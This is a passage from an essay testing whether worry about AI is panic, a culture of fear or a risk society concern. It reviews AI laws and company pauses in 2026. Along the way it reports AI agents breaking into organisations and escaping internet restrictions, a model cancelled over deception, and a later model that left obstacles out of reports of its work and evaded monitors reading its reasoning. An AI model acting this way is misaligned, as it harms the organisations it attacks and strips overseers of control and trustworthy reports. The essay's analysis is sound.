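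The public was much gloomier about jobs, with 64 per cent expecting AI to lead to fewer of them over the next 20 years, compared with 39 per cent of experts. But someone who knows how to build a language model doesn't necessarily know how many accountants a company will employ once it uses one, so economists would make a better comparison.

### How the predictions fare

The prediction about rich and safe countries fits the averages, but it fails as a general rule because South Korea and Brazil show the opposite pattern. What people expect to gain from AI explains the averages at least as well. The prediction about unrelated dangers holds only weakly, and it is the least useful of the four because anxious people exist in every culture.

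Nobody yet knows whether worldview matters more than knowledge in shaping fear of AI. Existing results give little support to either explanation, since party, ideology and education all predict very little of that fear. If fear of AI becomes a party dispute like climate change, Wildavsky's theory will have much more support than it does now.

Worry about AI rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, so the claim that alarm ignores evidence is wrong if it means that worry never responds to events. But worry then stayed level for three years while AI improved quickly, so it doesn't follow capability closely. Furedi's theory might explain why so many people were ready to be worried in 2023, but not why they became worried then or why young Americans have become more worried since.

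## Do governments and companies treat AI with precaution?

Furedi and Wildavsky also argued that a fearful society holds technology back before anyone has shown that it does harm. Surveys show how people feel about AI, but this claim is about how societies behave, which is easier to check because laws and product releases are public.

Strong precaution has three marks:

- The developer has to prove that a product is safe, so nobody else has to prove that it is dangerous.
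- An authority has to approve the product before anyone can use it.
- Activity stops when people suspect harm, without waiting for proof.

Supporters of precaution describe it in much the same way. In *The precautionary principle under fire*, Read and O'Riordan call shifting the burden of proof the principle's "most ambitious claim", and they would rather risk a false alarm than miss a real danger.

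The European Union's rules on genetically modified crops have all three marks. A company must submit safety studies and get authorisation before farmers can plant a new crop. The EU approved none from 1998 to 2004, and European farmers still grow hardly any genetically modified crops.

### What the laws require

Few AI laws come close to this:

| Rule | Developer must prove safety | Approval before release | Activity stops on suspicion |
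|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Partly | For some products | Partly |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Partly | No | Partly |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| Illinois law on AI therapy | No, because proof wouldn't help | No, because companies can't offer it at all | Yes |
| White House accord | No | No | No |
| China's rules for public chatbots | Yes, mainly about content | Yes | Yes |

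The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most precautionary of the general Western laws on AI. It bans a few uses outright, such as reading workers' emotions. For high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, developers must test and document a system before selling it. But most will certify their own systems, and they only have to show that they met a list of requirements, not that the system is harmless. Regulators can act against a system that complies with the Act if they have good reason to think it is risky. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need permission to release a model.

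The high-risk duties haven't taken effect yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, an amending law that came into force six days earlier moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards weren't ready, though it was also under pressure to help European companies compete. While delaying these rules about expected harms, the EU used the same amendments to ban a harm that had already happened, AI-generated intimate images, which users of the chatbot Grok had made in huge numbers months earlier.

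California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. A company that published an alarming risk assessment of a model could still release it, as long as the company followed its own plan. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, is similar. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that clause away. SB 1047, the California bill Governor Newsom vetoed, had a similar clause.

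Illinois went much further, but on a much narrower subject. In August 2025 it banned companies from offering therapy by AI, and let licensed therapists use it mainly for support tasks. Legislators had heard reports of chatbots giving dangerous advice. But a few months earlier, Dartmouth College had published a randomised trial in which a chatbot designed for therapy reduced symptoms of depression. A company whose chatbot did equally well would still break the law by offering it as therapy in Illinois, so Wildavsky's complaint about trial without error fits this law better than any other on the list.

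The White House accord of September 2026 is at the other extreme. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page on which six companies agreed to internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and board oversight. All of it is voluntary, so an auditor who objected to a model could embarrass the company but couldn't stop the release. On 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, officials and the companies agreed that the companies will hire auditors by the end of the year and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027.

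In June, President Trump had also ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine powerful models before their release. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute when the scheme was still a rumour, ranked such schemes fairly low on their scale of extraordinary interventions, and licensing and approval of each new model much higher.

China does require approval in practice. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to complete a security assessment and register the model with the internet regulator. It must test the model on large sets of questions, many of them about politically forbidden content. Showing that a chatbot avoids such content doesn't show that people can keep control of it. Newer rules on humanlike AI took effect in July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba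 would disable custom humanlike agents as the date approached.

### What the companies did

Anthropic once promised something close to strong precaution. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

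Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, largely because of what its rivals were doing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The earliest known break-in by Anthropic's models came later, in April. When the company dropped the pledge, no failure had shown that it was needed, nor had any test shown that it was unnecessary.

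OpenAI's first pause followed a failure, the attack on Hugging Face. The company stopped reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports that monitoring now takes up roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. But smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

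The company also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, a model that hadn't taken part in the attack. On 7 August it said that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI was acting on suspicion, before any failure by Astra itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had slowed its own model over cyber risks before.

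The suspicion turned out to be correct, and OpenAI released the model anyway. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September both that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, which began two days later. The company had some evidence for the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. Still, OpenAI set the standard and decided that Astra had met it, whereas the European rules on modified crops don't let a seed company do both.

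By late October, every paying ChatGPT user could use a model that met OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the new model cost developers half as much as the one it replaced. OpenAI suggested using it for tasks such as entering invoices into accounting software.

OpenAI's second pause also followed a failure, in which an agent got around its internet restrictions in September. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says the company repaired the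 flaws it found before resuming. This is close to what Wildavsky recommended, since OpenAI deliberately looked for errors and corrected them, though a company could also do this before an agent escapes.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed in testing, before any customer had used it. The model didn't meet OpenAI's safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). In this case OpenAI did require evidence of safety from itself, and it gave up a product when it didn't get that evidence.

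But customers had something better about seven weeks after news of the cancellation, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI's own report, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* on the blog thezvi, found that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its accounts of its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

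Anthropic took the clearest corporate precaution of the year nine months after it dropped its pledge. On 30 November it said it had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. Amodei said no safety or security risk had prompted the six-week delay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had gone public eleven days earlier, so it now had public shareholders to answer to.

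But even this step came after AI agents had broken into several organisations. The delay was also short, at six weeks for one model, whereas the EU stopped approving modified crops for six years. Some people who worry about AI think this is far too little. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also on thezvi, calls Anthropic's idea of responsible practice "woefully inadequate".

### Spending and use in 2026

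This restraint took place during an enormous expansion. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips in its largest run ever. OpenAI's two training pauses totalled 25 days, although one very large run had to wait until 28 August.

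Use of AI also grew quickly. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2025 and more than 900 million a year later. McKinsey found in August 2026 that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent in 2025.

Wildavsky objected to societies that forbid trials, and hundreds of millions of people are already trying AI. Critics of precaution could reply that AI would have grown even faster without the fear, and it might have. But a new drug usually spends years in trials before a regulator lets doctors prescribe it, whereas OpenAI released Astra about four weeks after announcing that it might be dangerous.

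### The case against Europe

The critics' best evidence comes from Europe. Adam Thierer, who applied Wildavsky's ideas to AI, has argued for years that Europe has few large digital companies because its governments regulate first. In 2022, Furedi became director of MCC Brussels, a think tank hostile to much EU regulation.

They have an ally with much more influence in Brussels, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank. In a September 2024 report on European competitiveness for the European Commission, he wrote that many EU laws take a precautionary approach and gave the AI Act as an example. The Act places extra duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, regardless of what those models have done. A year later Draghi used precautionary reasoning himself when he called for a pause in the high-risk rules until people better understood their drawbacks.

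European regulators have also interrupted or delayed access to AI products. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data because it suspected breaches of privacy law, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. In 2024, Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish regulator objected to its plans to train on people's posts. Europeans got the assistant in March 2025, about 18 months after Americans. People who would have found it useful went without it during the delay, and nobody has shown that the delay protected them from much.

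It is harder to show that precaution explains why Europe builds so little AI. Stanford HAI counted 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. The AI Act's duties for such models did not begin until August 2025. China already required approval for public chatbots in 2024, but it produced five times as many notable models as Europe.

Draghi also gave several other explanations. European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which matters for data centres. The EU raised 5 per cent of the world's venture capital, while the United States raised 52 per cent. European startups also find it harder to grow because they have to deal with many national markets. Google bought DeepMind, Britain's leading AI company, in 2014, before the EU had passed either the AI Act or its current data protection law.

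AI adoption varies too much within Europe for EU law to explain most of it. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 20 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. The figure was about 42 per cent in Denmark and 5 per cent in Romania, although the same EU rules apply in both.

None of this fully rules out regulation as a cause. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so investors had years to take it into account before any of it applied. Data protection law had been raising costs since 2018. The comparison between Denmark and Romania also can't show how much AI both countries would use under lighter rules. Regulation probably slowed Europe somewhat, but Europe would very likely have been behind even without it.

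Defenders of precaution think their own side is losing. Read and O'Riordan argue that governments have steadily weakened the precautionary principle since the Rio Declaration, even in the EU, and that companies' voluntary promises are replacing formal rules. They were writing about the environment, but the postponed duties in Europe and the White House accord both fit their description.

### Fear without restraint

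The United States is among the most worried countries in the world, but it has no national law that requires approval for a new model, whereas we would expect the most frightened countries to have the strictest rules if fear led to restraint. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the grander term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, but the controls remained voluntary.

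The American government has been tough on one AI company, but not out of precaution. In 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the designation as a worrying example of state control.

China has much stricter controls on release than the United States and a much calmer public. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of people in China said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Censorship may make people in China answer such questions carefully, but the gap is very large. The Chinese government restricts chatbots mainly to control what people read, which doesn't require a fearful public.

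Strict Western rules tend to cover specific uses of AI whose victims are easy to picture, such as a patient who gets bad advice or a woman whose photograph someone has altered. Warnings of extinction get far more attention than these harms, but have mostly led to transparency laws, voluntary agreements and pauses of a few weeks. The term "precautionary society" therefore fits some European law and the Illinois ban, but poorly describes how governments and companies treat the most powerful models.

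That could change. Amodei's latest proposals include mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says companies should have to document safety before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, though it treats a full safety case, like those nuclear operators prepare, as a goal. If governments made such documents a condition of release, American AI law would have at least two of the three marks.

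Furedi could answer that a culture of fear shows in how people talk about the future, whatever their governments do. This would protect his account of the public mood but weaken his case that the mood is harmful, because one of the main harms was supposed to be that it keeps people from trying technology.

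## Does calling AI worry a risk society concern answer the charge of panic?

If Furedi's supporters say that a culture of fear shows in how people talk, whatever their governments do, they have to show that the talk is excessive. Sociology offers worried people a reply, which is that theirs isn't a panic but the kind of concern Ulrich Beck expected in a risk society. Sheldon Ungar separated the two in 2001, long before ChatGPT. Neither he nor Beck, who died in 2015, used the distinction to defend worry about today's AI, but someone else could do so in four steps:

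1. Worry about AI has lasted for years, experts lead part of it, it is about physical harm, and it has no fixed villain.
2. A moral panic is brief, concerns a threat to moral values and has a villain, so worry about AI isn't one.
3. It is therefore a risk society concern.
4. Risk society concerns respond to real changes in technology, so worry about AI is reasonable.

### How far the defence gets

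The first step is roughly true of loss of control and extinction, but not of jobs, where the harm isn't physical. The share of Americans mainly concerned about AI has barely changed since 2023, and some of the gravest warnings come from people who build it.

It is less certain that worry about AI lacks a villain. Cavanagh examined British newspaper coverage of the internet between 1995 and 2000, when the obvious folk devil was the paedophile in the chatroom. Newspapers also blamed internet service providers, pornographers and foreign governments with lax laws. In August 1996 The Observer singled out two people who worked in the industry as links in an international paedophile chain. The episode therefore combined a folk devil with shifting blame, which Ungar had assigned to different kinds of alarm. Blame for AI currently shifts between companies and governments, but a particular chief executive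 could still become the folk devil.

Sociologists also disagree about what a moral panic requires. Goode (2008), in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, finds it hard to imagine one without a folk devil. David, Rohloff and colleagues, in *The Idea of Moral Panic*, describe ten continuing disputes about the concept.

The sociologist Sean Hier rejected Ungar's division in 2003. According to Cavanagh, Hier argued that moral alarm and worry about risk are converging, so that people turn calculations of danger into judgements about who is behaving badly. Garland also thinks the distinction "can be overdrawn", because reactions that begin with threats to life often end by questioning the morality of how people live. Neither was writing about AI, but Jacob Coxon's accusation that the industry was gambling with people's lives fits their description because it is both a claim about danger and a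 moral charge.

Hier is awkward to cite in support of the defence, because he thought this convergence was helping panics to multiply. A risk society would then be a likely place to find them.

The third step is also unjustified, because some worries, such as fear of flying, are neither moral panics nor risk society concerns. Even if worry about AI is a risk society concern in Beck's sense, the fourth step doesn't follow.

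Fear of mobile phones met every condition in the first step. It lasted for years, some scientists shared it, it was about cancer, and blame shifted among manufacturers, network operators and regulators. The phones were an industrial product whose effects might take decades to appear. Yet phones probably don't cause brain cancer. Concern about the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer met much the same conditions, and it was right. Beck's category contains both worries, so putting worry about AI in it doesn't tell us which of the two it resembles.

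Beck didn't claim that a risk society would worry accurately. In *Living in the world risk society*, Beck (2006) considered the objection that such worry was hysteria, because Europeans were fretting over "luxury risks" while people in war zones faced much worse. He answered that a risk is the anticipation of a catastrophe, and that people who anticipate one feel compelled to act. He called it "irrelevant" whether their world is objectively safer than others. He gave the same answer in *Living in and coping with world risk society* (Beck, 2011).

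Calling AI worry a risk society concern explains why people act on it, but doesn't show that they are right to. If they would feel the same compulsion in a safer world, they will sometimes act on very little evidence. Beck accepted this. He wrote that when a catastrophe could threaten everyone, the line between rationality and hysteria "becomes blurred", and that politicians suffer more for doing too little than for overreacting. Those are reasons to expect overreaction in a risk society. Beck also believed the dangers were new and serious, but he needed separate evidence for that, and so does anyone who makes the same claim about AI.

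### An episode or a disposition

A culture of fear critic can accept the first three steps without giving up the critique. If fear comes from a lasting disposition, the worry should last too. Expert leadership is consistent with the account given by Lewis, who blames an elite that has stopped believing in human agency. A concern with physical harm fits Furedi's claim that safety has become a value in its own right.

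Furedi's theory can even explain why a panic might lack a villain. He began *Culture of Fear* to explain repeated panics over food, drugs and technology, and came to see a wider outlook behind them. In 2009 he argued that Western societies no longer agree on whom to blame for misfortunes, which is a reason to connect fear with the state of moral language. The title of his chapter in Hier's collection *Moral Panic and the Politics of Anxiety*, *The objectification of fear and the grammar of morality* (Furedi, 2011), pairs the two.

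A moral panic of the kind Cohen described depends on a widely shared moral code, because editors and bishops can defend a code only if most people accept it. If Furedi is right that the code has weakened, such panics should become rarer while fear becomes more general. His essay for spiked describes something like this, a fear that extends from terrorism and global warming to the "quiet fears" of everyday life. He hasn't applied the point to AI, but it would lead one to expect a long worry with no agreed culprit.

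Calling AI worry a risk society concern therefore moves the charge from a passing episode to a whole culture:

| | Moral panic | Culture of fear |
|---|---|---|
| What the critic accuses | An episode of alarm | A society's lasting disposition |
| Evidence the critic needs | A sudden surge, a villain, broad agreement, and more alarm than the danger warrants | A readiness to fear many unrelated things, and more alarm than those dangers warrant |
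| Does the new label remove the charge? | It removes the name, but people may still be overreacting | No, because the critic already expects a lasting worry without a villain |

The charge that a whole culture exaggerates danger is harder to prove, because it takes evidence about many dangers instead of one. It also does less to discredit any particular worry, because Western societies could exaggerate most dangers without exaggerating the danger of AI.

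### How much worry would be proportionate?

Both charges require the worry to be out of proportion to the danger. Furedi might try to drop this requirement, since he is more interested in how people interpret their experience than in how much fear they feel. But then he would be criticising only the way people discuss AI, and they can discuss a real danger in a fearful way. To say that they worry too much, he needs some estimate of the danger.

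Goode, who helped write the five-part checklist for moral panics, thinks researchers can tell when alarm is out of proportion to the threat. His example is the American alarm over LSD in the 1960s. In 1966 the head of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD the greatest threat facing the country, worse than the Vietnam War. A 1967 paper in the journal *Science* reported that the drug damaged chromosomes, and the news spread nationwide, but a detailed refutation in 1971 got far less attention. Alcohol could also cause delusions, and it harmed unborn children, yet it provoked much less outrage.

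Goode draws on cases like this to list clues that a concern is likely to be disproportionate: horror stories turn out to be false, people present rare outcomes as typical, they use words such as "plague", politicians propose suspending constitutional rights, and activists attach their own causes to the alarm. Some talk about AI would fit several of these.

The clues describe how people behave when they are alarmed, which isn't the same as how much danger they are in. In the 1980s newspapers called AIDS a plague, people passed on false stories about catching it from toilet seats, and some American politicians wanted to quarantine the infected. AIDS has since killed more than 40 million people. The panic did a lot of harm to gay men, but it would have been badly wrong to infer from it that the disease was a minor problem.

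Goode's comparison with alcohol is better evidence than his clues because it sets one harm against another. The writer Simon Watney argued that a sociologist who calls a reaction excessive is only measuring it against his own picture of the world. Garland defends comparisons like Goode's, replying that facts can settle part of the question, including how often something happens and even how large a risk is. He accepts Watney's point for moral judgements. The chance of an AI disaster is a question of fact, but how much medical progress is worth giving up to reduce it is partly a question of values, so two people who agree on the chance could still disagree about how worried to be.

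Garland also describes an expert on moral panics who changed his mind only after looking at the facts. Philip Jenkins, who had written several books debunking social scares, set out to show that child pornography on the internet was another exaggerated menace. He found a great deal of it, much of it worse than he had imagined, and ended up trying to raise the alarm.

#### When nobody can calculate the danger

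There may be no evidence of how large Beck's typical dangers are. Ungar thought this protected risk society worries from the charge of exaggeration, since nobody can show that a worry is too great without knowing the size of the danger. For the same reason, defenders of the worry can't show that it is about right.

Goode found a contradiction in the arguments of Cornwell and Linders, two critics of the moral panic concept. They said that disproportion was impossible to measure, but also that the fear of LSD had been a rational response to a real threat. People make the same mistake about AI if they call the danger incalculable and their own worry proportionate. So do critics who say that nobody can know the odds of extinction and then call fear of it irrational.

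Beck saw that ignorance weakens the case for dismissing a danger as well as the case for acting on it. Like Furedi, he treated the invasion of Iraq as a striking case of acting without knowledge. But he added that assuming there was no danger would have been "equally based on not-knowing".

Another of Beck's examples shows how long such ignorance can last. At a conference in Britain, a colleague suggested that the risk society was a theory for Germans, who had the luxury of fussing about security. The BSE crisis broke out a couple of months later. In 1997, researchers writing in *Nature* projected that the human form of the disease would eventually affect anywhere from 75 to 80,000 people. Nobody could have proved then whether an official who prepared for 80,000 cases was being sensible or panicking. Britain has had a little under 180 cases so far. Even now, that figure doesn't show how many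 people would have died if the government hadn't banned the riskiest cattle parts from human food in 1989.

People are rarely completely ignorant of the odds, though, and a rough estimate can be enough to justify a light precaution or rule out a very burdensome one. Neither side can prove its case only when the precaution falls between those extremes. This way of judging proportion applies to what people do about a danger, not how frightened they feel, which is an advantage because nobody knows the correct amount of fear.

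### Explaining a fear away

Critics who can't measure a danger often explain why people believe in it, for example by showing how it was staged for the public. Beck thought every modern risk reaches the public this way, because a catastrophe that hasn't happened is invisible until people model it, film it or put it in a headline. But in his book *World at Risk* (2007), staging a risk doesn't mean faking it. After British police foiled a real plot to blow up airliners in 2006, millions of passengers had to stop carrying bottles of liquid through airports, although they experienced the plot only through the news and the queue at security. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, Beck calls a risk "doubtful and real" at once. Showing that films and open letters staged the danger of AI therefore doesn't settle whether the warnings are true, because true warnings are staged as well as false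 ones.

A debunking explanation is more ambitious. It is meant to weaken the case for a belief by explaining why people hold it. Wildavsky gave one in his 1979 letter about nuclear power, when he suggested looking for the perception of risk less in "what is out there" and more in "what is in us". Lewis's claim that fear of AI reflects an elite's loss of faith in people has the same form.

Explaining where a fear comes from weakens the case for it only if the same process would have produced the fear whether or not the danger was real. For example, a smoke alarm that is stuck on sounds with or without a fire, so its noise is no evidence of one. But suppose an alarm always sounds in a fire, and burnt toast also sets it off on one day in five when there is no fire. If fires happen on one day in 1,000, the noise raises the chance of a fire that day to about one in 200. Its noise is therefore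 still a reason to check for a fire, even though most of its alarms are false.

To discredit fear of AI completely, a critic would have to show that Western culture is like an alarm stuck on, producing fear whether or not there is danger. If the culture is only oversensitive, its fear is still some evidence of danger. Even a successful debunking would only remove the fear as evidence. It wouldn't show that AI is safe or change the other evidence about its risks.

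Public worry about AI seems to respond to events, since it jumped in the months after ChatGPT appeared. But the debunkers reasonably point out that people were reacting to a program that wrote fluent essays and to the headlines that followed. The public would probably have reacted the same way whether future systems were going to be easy or impossible to control. The jump is therefore good evidence that people noticed AI getting better, but poor evidence about whether anybody will lose control of it.

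A worry that comes with reasons is much harder to debunk. A woman who inherited a terror of gas from her mother may call an engineer without good cause, but his meter will show whether there is a leak. Some AI researchers may have gone into safety because they read too much science fiction, but if they say that a system trained to pass tests may learn to cheat on them, others can train one and check.

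The explanations also need evidence. Garland mentions the sociologist Paul Rock's criticism that writers on moral panics often fail to show that the deeper anxieties they describe exist, or that they caused the alarm. Lewis would have to show that AI experts lost faith in humanity before they began to fear machines, and that they would have worried less had they kept that faith. Otherwise, what the experts learned about AI may have made them gloomy about humanity's prospects.

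Wildavsky had a better argument than most debunkers because he considered many fears together rather than just one. If people take up 100 new fears in a decade and only five turn out to be justified, someone who hears about one of them and knows nothing else should give it a 5 per cent chance of being justified. This is a good reason to start out sceptical of a new alarm, but it quickly stops mattering once people learn something about the particular danger, as they have about AI.

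### Optimism about AI

Optimists should have to pass the same test. Would they have been hopeful about AI whether or not it was safe?

Many people who are optimistic about AI would probably be optimistic even if it were dangerous. An investor who has put a fund into AI companies has a reason to expect the best regardless of how the systems behave. People who thought the work was too dangerous are less likely to have become AI researchers or stayed in the field, so the remaining experts would be fairly optimistic even if the pessimists were right. Ipsos found that excitement about AI seems tied to economic outlook, and a growing economy doesn't make AI any easier to control. James Woudhuysen was already reassuring readers about AI years before ChatGPT.

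A weakness of Furedi's own preference for confident societies is that confidence doesn't help them distinguish harmful technologies from beneficial ones. Confident Western societies put lead in petrol and asbestos in schools, and they also developed vaccines and jet travel. Confidence therefore wouldn't help anyone judge whether AI is more like asbestos or more like vaccines.

Worried people can dismiss their critics too, by accusing them of denial. Cohen later wrote about denial, and Garland presents it and moral panic as opposite errors. People in denial may claim that nothing happened, that what happened wasn't what it looked like, or that it wasn't so bad. Someone who calls the attack on Hugging Face an ordinary security failure might be making the second claim, and might be correct. Until somebody establishes what the agents did and why, calling that person a denier is no better supported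 than calling their opponent a panicker. Garland points out that sociologists have never developed a category for a reaction that is about right, although they need some idea of what one would be to call anything a panic or a denial.

The test needn't treat all optimists and pessimists alike. If an engineer becomes calmer after trying and failing to make an agent misbehave, that engineer's hope depends on the facts and deserves more weight than an investor's.

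### What would count against a culture of fear?

Debunking is most tempting when no observation could count against it. So far Furedi's supporters have been able to fit nearly everything into their account. They can say that ChatGPT merely triggered the jump in worry, that the long plateau afterwards reveals the underlying disposition, and that weak laws don't matter because the fear is in what people say. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but together they leave it unclear what a society without a culture of fear would look like.

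One way to test the thesis would be to count the technologies that people didn't fear. Furedi's books collect scares, so they can't show how often people fear new technology. In the years he was writing about, people in the same countries took happily to smartphones, online banking and laser eye surgery, and many have more recently injected themselves with new weight-loss drugs. Researchers could draw a random sample of new technologies, ideally before anyone knew which would turn out to be harmful, and record how people felt about each. Sales figures alone wouldn't be enough, since many people use AI while distrusting it. If Western publics greeted most of the sample with pleasure or indifference, it would be hard to argue that they see change mainly as a threat.

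Another test would be how people respond to good news. Suppose independent evaluators count unauthorised actions by AI agents for five years, and the rate falls by 90% while the agents become more capable. Furedi's thesis will look stronger if people who know about the record stay just as frightened of AI agents, and weaker if their fear falls along with the rate.

Furedi's supporters could still say that the fear had moved to something else, and they could always find another fear to cite. To test this claim, researchers would have to list, before the study began, which fears would count as replacements, and then check whether worry about them rose more than it did among people who hadn't heard the good news.

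### Agents, jobs and extinction

"AI worry" covers several worries, and the charge of overreaction fares differently against each.

AI agents acting without authorisation have already done some damage. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations. It is hard to explain away worry about such incidents as a product of a fearful culture, because an intrusion leaves traces in a company's records however anxious its staff are. The worry is also becoming less like the ones Beck described. The incidents recur, so people can count them, and a company that causes one can compensate the victim if the damage is limited. Insurers may become able to price the risk.

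People could still exaggerate the problem by taking GPT-5.6 Sol's bad results in OpenAI's simulations of the Hugging Face incident as typical of agents doing office work. That would be the error on Goode's list of treating an unusual outcome as the normal one. People could also understate the problem by taking GPT-6 Astra's clean record in the same simulations as proof of safety, which would mean trusting a company's test of its own product. But worry is warranted, and evaluators can find out how much.

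Job loss fits Beck's category poorly. Employers often buy software to employ fewer people, so the harm isn't always an unforeseen side effect. Governments can compensate workers with unemployment benefits and retraining, and the workers know which employer dismissed them.

Job loss is also the easiest of the three worries to compare with a number. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, or about 20 million a year. The roughly 100,000 job cuts they had blamed on AI in 2026 would be about half of 1 per cent of that yearly total. On these figures, saying that AI has already caused mass unemployment would be an overreaction. But school-leavers and new graduates worry about not being hired, which layoff figures don't measure. Economists can investigate that with payroll records, and until they have a clear answer, nobody should dismiss the worry as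 panic.

People who dismiss worry about AI as panic have some historical support on jobs, because people have feared automation before and there turned out to be plenty of work. In 1964 a group of American academics and activists warned President Johnson that automation was breaking the link between work and income. Over the next ten years, the number of jobs in the United States rose by about 20 million. Fear of automation is therefore weak evidence that jobs will disappear, but it isn't worthless, because the hand-loom weavers of early nineteenth-century England were right to fear the power loom.

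Of the worries about AI, human extinction best fits Beck's description, because nobody can calculate, confine or insure against it. But calling it a risk society concern does the least to defend this worry, because those same features leave its defenders without the evidence they would need to show that it is proportionate. Critics lack that evidence too, so they can't show that it's a panic. Published estimates of the risk differ enormously, and the public's fear adds little evidence, because people would probably have been about as afraid whether the risk was large or small.

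Critics may feel freer to mock this worry because nobody has died. Garland noticed that sociologists who studied moral panics refused to use the term for the American reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001, even though the reaction seemed to fit the model. One reason was that they were unsure how large the threat was, but he thinks the main reason was respect for grief and for the victims. A critic might show the same tact towards a translator who has lost her job but not towards a researcher who fears a future harm, though this difference in tact would not show that the researcher's fear has less evidence behind it.

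People can still gather indirect evidence about the risk of extinction. Most accounts of how AI could kill everyone assume that its operators would fail to contain it, though extinction would require much more than an escape. The assumption that containment would fail will become more plausible if companies keep failing to confine agents to their tests, and less plausible if they succeed for years with much more capable systems. However, a system that was hiding its abilities would produce the same reassuring record for a while.
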